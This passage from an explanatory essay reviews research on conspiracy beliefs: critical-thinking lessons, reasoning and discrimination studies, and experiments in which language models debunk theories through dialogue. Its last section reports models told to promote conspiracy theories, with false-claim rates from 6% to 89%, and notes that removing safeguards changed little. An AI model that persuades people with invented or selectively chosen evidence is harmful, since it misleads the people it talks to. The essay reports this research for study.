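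More suspicion can still be an improvement if most theories are unsound. Suppose that ten out of every 100 theories a person meets are sound. Before the lesson, the person wrongly accepts 36 theories and wrongly rejects four. Afterward, the person wrongly accepts 18 and wrongly rejects six. The lesson has prevented 18 false beliefs but caused the person to miss two more real conspiracies, which is worthwhile unless missing a real conspiracy is more than nine times as bad as believing in a false one. Someone who agrees with Harris that conspiracy theories have a poor record could defend the lesson this way. But its benefit then comes from the low base rate of sound theories, and the person still can't tell which theories deserve attention.

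### A lesson against blind scepticism

To find out whether lessons improve discernment, researchers have to test people on sound theories as well as unsound ones. O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan (2024), in *True discernment or blind scepticism*, did this with plausible and implausible theories that participants had not met before. In two studies with 1,766 people, they compared a new lesson in discernment with three established methods, which were priming, inoculation and an active form of inoculation. According to University College Cork's *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories* (2025), the new lesson discouraged blind scepticism and reminded people not to reject an idea just because someone had labelled it a conspiracy.

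The researchers also used a new test that asks people to reason about conspiracy theories rather than say which ones they believe. *The Critical Thinking About Conspiracies (CTAC) Test* (2025) describes the test's development in five studies with 3,977 people. The test takes five to ten minutes, and its results suggest that judging plausible theories well and judging implausible ones well are related but separate abilities.

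The table shows which treatments had a statistically significant effect on each outcome.

| Outcome | Both kinds of inoculation | Discernment lesson | Priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less susceptible to new implausible theories | Yes | No | No |
| Better reasoning about both plausible and implausible theories | No | Yes | No |
| Fewer unwarranted beliefs | Yes | No | No |
| Lower general belief in conspiracies | No | No | No |
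| Different judgements of how likely invented theories were | No | No | No |

The effects ranged from small to moderate (d = 0.14 to 0.72). Inoculation reduced belief in implausible theories, but people reasoned no better about plausible ones. The discernment lesson was the only treatment that improved reasoning about both. Greater credulity alone would have improved reasoning about plausible theories but worsened it about implausible ones, so the result suggests that people became more skilled.

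That skill did not carry over into what people believed. The discernment lesson did not significantly reduce unwarranted beliefs, and none of the treatments changed people's judgements of how likely a conspiracy was. That last result is the study's most important one for assigning probabilities. People may have learned to recognise a good argument without learning how much it should change their confidence.

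### Reasoning ability and blanket rejection

Teaching people to reason looks promising partly because people who reason better tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories. In *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, Yelbuz, Madan and Alper combined 145 samples and found a correlation of −0.19 between conspiracy belief and reflective thinking, the habit of checking one's first answer. The relationship is weak, accounting for less than 4% of the variation in belief. In *Looking for Truth*, a study of 409 Slovak adults, skill at scientific reasoning predicted lower belief in medical and political conspiracy theories, while analytic thinking predicted lower belief only in political ones.

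Most such studies ask only about poorly supported theories, so they can show that good reasoners reject bad theories, but not whether they accept good ones. In *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, Robson, Martire and colleagues (2026) asked people about 16 unverified theories and 16 verified conspiracies, defined as those now part of the official record. Participants in three studies (247, 663 and 343 people) rated how true each claim was from 0 to 9.

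Robson and colleagues scored how well people told verified conspiracies from unverified ones. The score can be read as the chance that a person rates a random verified conspiracy higher than a random unverified one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The average scores were 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63, so most people did only slightly better than chance. The general population would probably score higher, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people who had endorsed implausible claims.

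In the last two studies, Robson and colleagues divided participants into three groups. Good discriminators scored at least about 0.7. The rest were indiscriminate believers if they tended to call claims true, and indiscriminate sceptics if they tended to call them false. Everyone also took tests of general knowledge, scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection. In one question from the reflection test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5.

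| Average score | Indiscriminate believers | Indiscriminate sceptics | Good discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2** | | | |
| General knowledge (out of 100) | 71 | 71 | 78 |
| Cognitive reflection (out of 7) | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Scientific reasoning (out of 11) | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| **Study 3** | | | |
| General knowledge (out of 100) | 71 | 72 | 80 |
| Cognitive reflection (out of 7) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
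| Scientific reasoning (out of 11) | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

The good discriminators did best on every test in both studies. The sceptics and believers did not differ significantly in Study 2, but in Study 3 the sceptics did better on cognitive reflection and scientific reasoning. These sceptics were slightly better discriminators than the believers, and their advantage disappeared once Robson and colleagues controlled for discrimination. They conclude that indiscriminate disbelief, like indiscriminate belief, is associated with weaker reasoning.

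The evidence suggests that people who reject everything reason worse than good discriminators, but it doesn't show that rejecting everything is as bad as believing everything. In all three studies, people who tended to reject conspiracy claims reasoned slightly better than people who tended to accept them. The good discriminators themselves leaned towards rejecting claims. The studies are also correlational, so they don't show that teaching someone to reason would make them a better discriminator.

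The score may partly measure memory. Someone who has read about Iran-Contra can rate it as true without weighing any evidence, which could help explain why general knowledge predicted discrimination in all three studies. Robson and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect beliefs formed over a lifetime, and that some of the unverified theories may be true, in which case the score would penalise people who were right.

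### Plausible theories about invented countries

Invented theories avoid the problem of memory. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition*, describe two studies from their laboratory that used such theories. For the first, people rated a set of invented theories, and the researchers picked three that seemed plausible and three that seemed implausible. The plausible ones included a shadowy organisation using artificial intelligence to influence elections, and the implausible ones included a government staging a terrorist attack to stay in power.

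A new group of participants then rated the six theories. People who did worse on the cognitive reflection test, or who found profound-sounding nonsense more convincing, tended to believe the implausible theories more. None of the measures of thinking was related to belief in the plausible ones.

The plausible and implausible theories may have differed in other ways, so in the second study the researchers varied the evidence instead. Participants read about an event and several possible explanations, one of which was a conspiracy. Over three rounds, they received evidence that supported either the conspiracy or another explanation. Poor reasoners were more likely than good reasoners to believe in the conspiracy when the evidence was against it, but reasoning ability was unrelated to belief when the evidence favoured it.

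These results fit the idea that good reasoners follow the evidence rather than reject conspiracies on principle. If they rejected all conspiracies, they would have believed the supported ones less than other people did. But they were no better than others at accepting supported conspiracies, only at rejecting unsupported ones. Both studies also took place in Germany, where people may reasonably find such plots less likely than people in more corrupt countries do.

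### Training in probability

None of the studies in O'Mahony and colleagues' 2023 review, which covered papers found in June 2021, trained people to use base rates, likelihood ratios or Bayes' rule on conspiracy claims. The review notes that other experiments had reduced the conjunction fallacy by getting people to think more carefully. But most research on conspiracy beliefs measures only how strongly people endorse theories, so it can't show whether their reasoning about probability improved. The short Bayesian training that made intelligence analysts more consistent is encouraging, but the problems they worked on didn't involve conspiracy theories.

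It is also unclear whether a general lesson in probability would do much to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports Stasielowicz's finding that fact-checking a particular theory tended to reduce belief more than teaching general rules of scepticism. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, write that there has been little systematic evidence that college classes in critical thinking teach good reasoning, though their own results suggest that such classes can reduce bias.

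However, Stasielowicz's comparison ranks treatments by how much they reduce belief, so it is not a fair test of probability training. A lesson in Bayes' rule should sometimes raise belief. If someone gives a theory 5% and then learns of evidence that is 50 times as likely under the theory as under its rival, they should raise their probability to about 72%. Someone who stayed at 5% would believe less in the conspiracy but would have reasoned worse. A proper trial would assign people to the lesson at random, give them cases with evidence on both sides, score their probabilities against the right answers, and test them again some months later.

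## Conversations that supply counterevidence

Supplying the facts about a single theory is a narrower task than teaching critical thinking, which has to work on theories the learner hasn't met yet. In Stasielowicz's analysis, supplying the facts usually lowered belief more, but it may leave people no better prepared for the next theory.

*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of arguing against a conspiracy theory. The study recruited 813 Hungarians and analysed the 709 who listened to every recording. Participants first heard a speech claiming that bankers, the European Union and Jews who secretly ruled the world were exploiting Hungary, and rated how far they agreed with it. They then heard a second recording that gave logical and numerical objections, ridiculed people who believe such things, or asked for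 sympathy with the accused groups. A control group heard a weather forecast instead.

Agreement fell slightly after the rational objections (d = 0.13) and the ridicule (d = 0.11), but did not change significantly after the appeal for sympathy (d = 0.05). Only the group that heard the rational objections ended with clearly lower agreement than the weather group (d = 0.27), and about half of that gap probably existed before the second recording. The ridicule also pointed out the speech's logical flaws, so the mockery may not have been what lowered agreement. Orosz and colleagues wonder whether the numbers and the logical style persuaded people more than the arguments did. Everybody in a group heard the same objections, whatever their own reasons for agreeing, and the researchers did not test them again later.

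### Answering each person's own reasons

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that standard rebuttals fail because believers in the same theory have different reasons for it. A language model can answer each person's reasons directly. Their experiments had four steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and the evidence that convinced them.
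2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, sums up the theory in one sentence. The participant rates their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the analysis leaves out anyone below 50.
3. The participant and the model exchange three rounds of messages, which takes about eight minutes. The model knows the participant's reasons and rating, and has instructions to argue against the theory. A control group talks to it about something else, such as whether cats or dogs are better.
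4. The participant rates the same sentence again.

Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, about 27% of the treated participants dropped below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Costello and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings right after the conversation. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories also fell, by about three points on average. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

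These figures come from the original paper, which was later corrected. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. They still report an average fall of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who reproduced the result with students in two independent experiments.

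### Removing one feature at a time

The conversations could have worked for reasons unrelated to evidence. People might defer to a machine because it seems neutral, warm to a patient listener, or give in when faced with a lot of text. In *Just the Facts* (November 2026), Costello and colleagues removed such features one at a time in two experiments with a total of 2,193 American believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
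|---|---|
| **First experiment (1,290 people)** | |
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| The model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The rated sentence omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate the theory before explaining their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
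| The model may not use facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (903 people)** | |
| Standard version | 14.6 |
| One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only banning the model from using facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The model still told these participants that their theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It told stories instead, and 91% of its first messages asked people to think of those affected by the event, such as the victims of September 11. This approach resembles the appeal for sympathy in the Hungarian experiment, which also had little effect.

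The short replies had half the words of the standard ones and a third fewer claims, yet they worked at least as well, so choosing the right facts may matter more than supplying many. The single message produced about 79% of the full effect. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half of the full effect, so rapport or apparent neutrality may still contribute. The ban also removed facts, sources and precise detail together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

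The effect doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, belief fell by a similar amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

### How far believers respond to evidence

Many psychologists have held that conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as a wish for certainty or loyalty to a group, and that believers therefore deflect any evidence they meet. Napolitano makes a similar claim in philosophy, that believers insulate their theories completely. Costello and colleagues think their results count against this view. In the second November experiment, 23% of those whose belief started above 50 ended below 50 after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Among people in the first experiment who called their theory very or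 extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by eight points.

Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A conversation with a language model substantially reduced their belief in it, and those who had viewed Jews unfavourably also came to view them more favourably. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) notes that such theories can have deep connections to religious, ethnic and political identities, which should make them especially hard to change.

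Most believers in these studies were therefore not totally insulated from counterevidence. But in the first November experiment, about 45% of the people who explained their reaction to the model's facts and arguments had not lowered their rating at all. The average change was also small by the standard of Bayes' rule. In the second experiment, the average rating fell from 80.5% to 65.9%, which matches a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1 against the theory. By comparison, the silence about a moon hoax involving all of NASA has a ratio of about 200 to 1 against the hoax, which should lower a rating of 80.5% to about 2%.

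A small change in belief can still be reasonable. A model instructed to argue against a theory will produce arguments against a true one too, and participants couldn't check its facts as they talked. As in Strevens's formula, doubt about the model's reliability reduces how much its arguments should lower the theory's probability. The effect was about two points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, which fits this explanation, though even people with low trust changed their belief by almost 11 points. Motivated reasoning would also produce small changes, so the size of the change doesn't show which explanation is right.

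The participants were paid volunteers for online surveys who had the conversation as part of a task. Committed believers may never start such a conversation. Costello and colleagues argue that conspiracy theories survive partly because people seldom meet good counterevidence that addresses their own reasons. That could be true of many ordinary believers but not of the people who organise conspiracy movements.

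### Theories a few days old

A language model can draw on decades of writing about the moon landings, but there has been little time to investigate an event from last week. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a model can still reduce conspiracy beliefs about recent events. They ran studies after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and after another killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants with conspiratorial views of these events (472 and 1,042 people, respectively) either debated those views with a model, read a list of 15 verified facts, or talked to the model about cats and dogs.

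The conversation lowered belief by about seven points more than the unrelated chat in both experiments. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and 6.5 after the Kirk killing, so the list was only about one point better than the unrelated chat. The facts in the list were accurate, but they did not address anyone's particular reasons for believing.

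When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts and reasoning and more often urged patience, asked questions and advised people to use reliable sources. These replies were still arguments, unlike the stories in the November experiment, because someone can learn from them that the evidence for a plot is missing. In the Kirk experiment, where more facts were available, the model argued much as it does about old theories. In 34 conversations, however, it made the serious mistake of telling people that Kirk had not been murdered.

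The fall in belief is harder to interpret here, because a lack of evidence for a plot should hardly change anyone's mind so soon after an event. But participants' suspicions averaged around 64 out of 100 at the start, which is high given so little evidence, so the model may have corrected an excessive starting probability. The same advice would have lowered belief in a White House plot in the first week of Watergate. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that an unfolding event may prove to be a real conspiracy, and hope that the method would fail in such cases if there were relevant evidence.

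They also looked for effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had debated it with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, however, the conversation had made no difference to suspicions about a shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for which participants had returned.

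### Better evidence or better judgement?

If the conversations taught people to weigh evidence, they should weigh it better afterwards without help. A fall in belief in other conspiracy theories doesn't show that they do, just as it didn't for the lessons in critical thinking.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested people's unaided judgement of news rather than conspiracy theories. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a model that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The discussion raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, entirely because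 they missed more fakes.

The AI may not have caused the decline, because everyone used it and no comparison group showed how much boredom or tiredness would have lowered the scores. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell less, and that drop could be due to chance. Still, accuracy showed no sign of improvement after three rounds of instruction. In an exploratory analysis, people whose model asked guiding questions tended to do better on fakes before each discussion, and those whose model gave away the answer at the start did worse. A conversation designed to teach might therefore need to withhold the facts that make the debunking conversations effective.

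It is also unclear how the conversations affect belief in well-supported theories. In the 2024 experiments, 1.2% of participants, roughly 26 people, named a theory that is certainly true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the margin of error ran from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. The effect differed significantly from the effect on other theories, which is encouraging. But MK Ultra is well documented, and a true theory that experts still reject would be a much harder test.

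### Arguing for the conspiracy

The same method can raise belief in false theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. A language model rated 91% of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of checkable claims that were false when the model argued for the theory.

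| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. When instructed to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 instead argued against it in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

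Participants evidently couldn't tell sound evidence from invented evidence during the conversations, which gives some support to Orosz and colleagues' worry about the appearance of rationality. If a model can move people about 12 points in either direction, being persuaded by it is almost no evidence about the theory unless one knows that the model had to tell the truth.

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the promoting effect by about two thirds without significantly weakening the debunking. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. Some of the effect remained, because a selection of true facts can mislead. Suppose there are 20 independent facts about the official's death on the stairs. Five are each twice as likely if there was a plot, and the other 15 are each twice as likely if it was an accident. Together they favour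 an accident by 1,024 to 1. If the model mentions only the first five, the listener hears evidence that favours a plot by 32 to 1, which raises a prior probability of 1% to 24%.

A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered people's belief below its starting level, by 5.8 points in the first experiment. The researchers gave these corrections immediately for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted. Debunking also produced more large changes. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against people's theory, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

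Arguing for a theory had much less effect on what people were willing to say in public than arguing against it. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation but rose by at most nine after a promoting one, though many people in the promoting conversations had become more confident that the theory was true.
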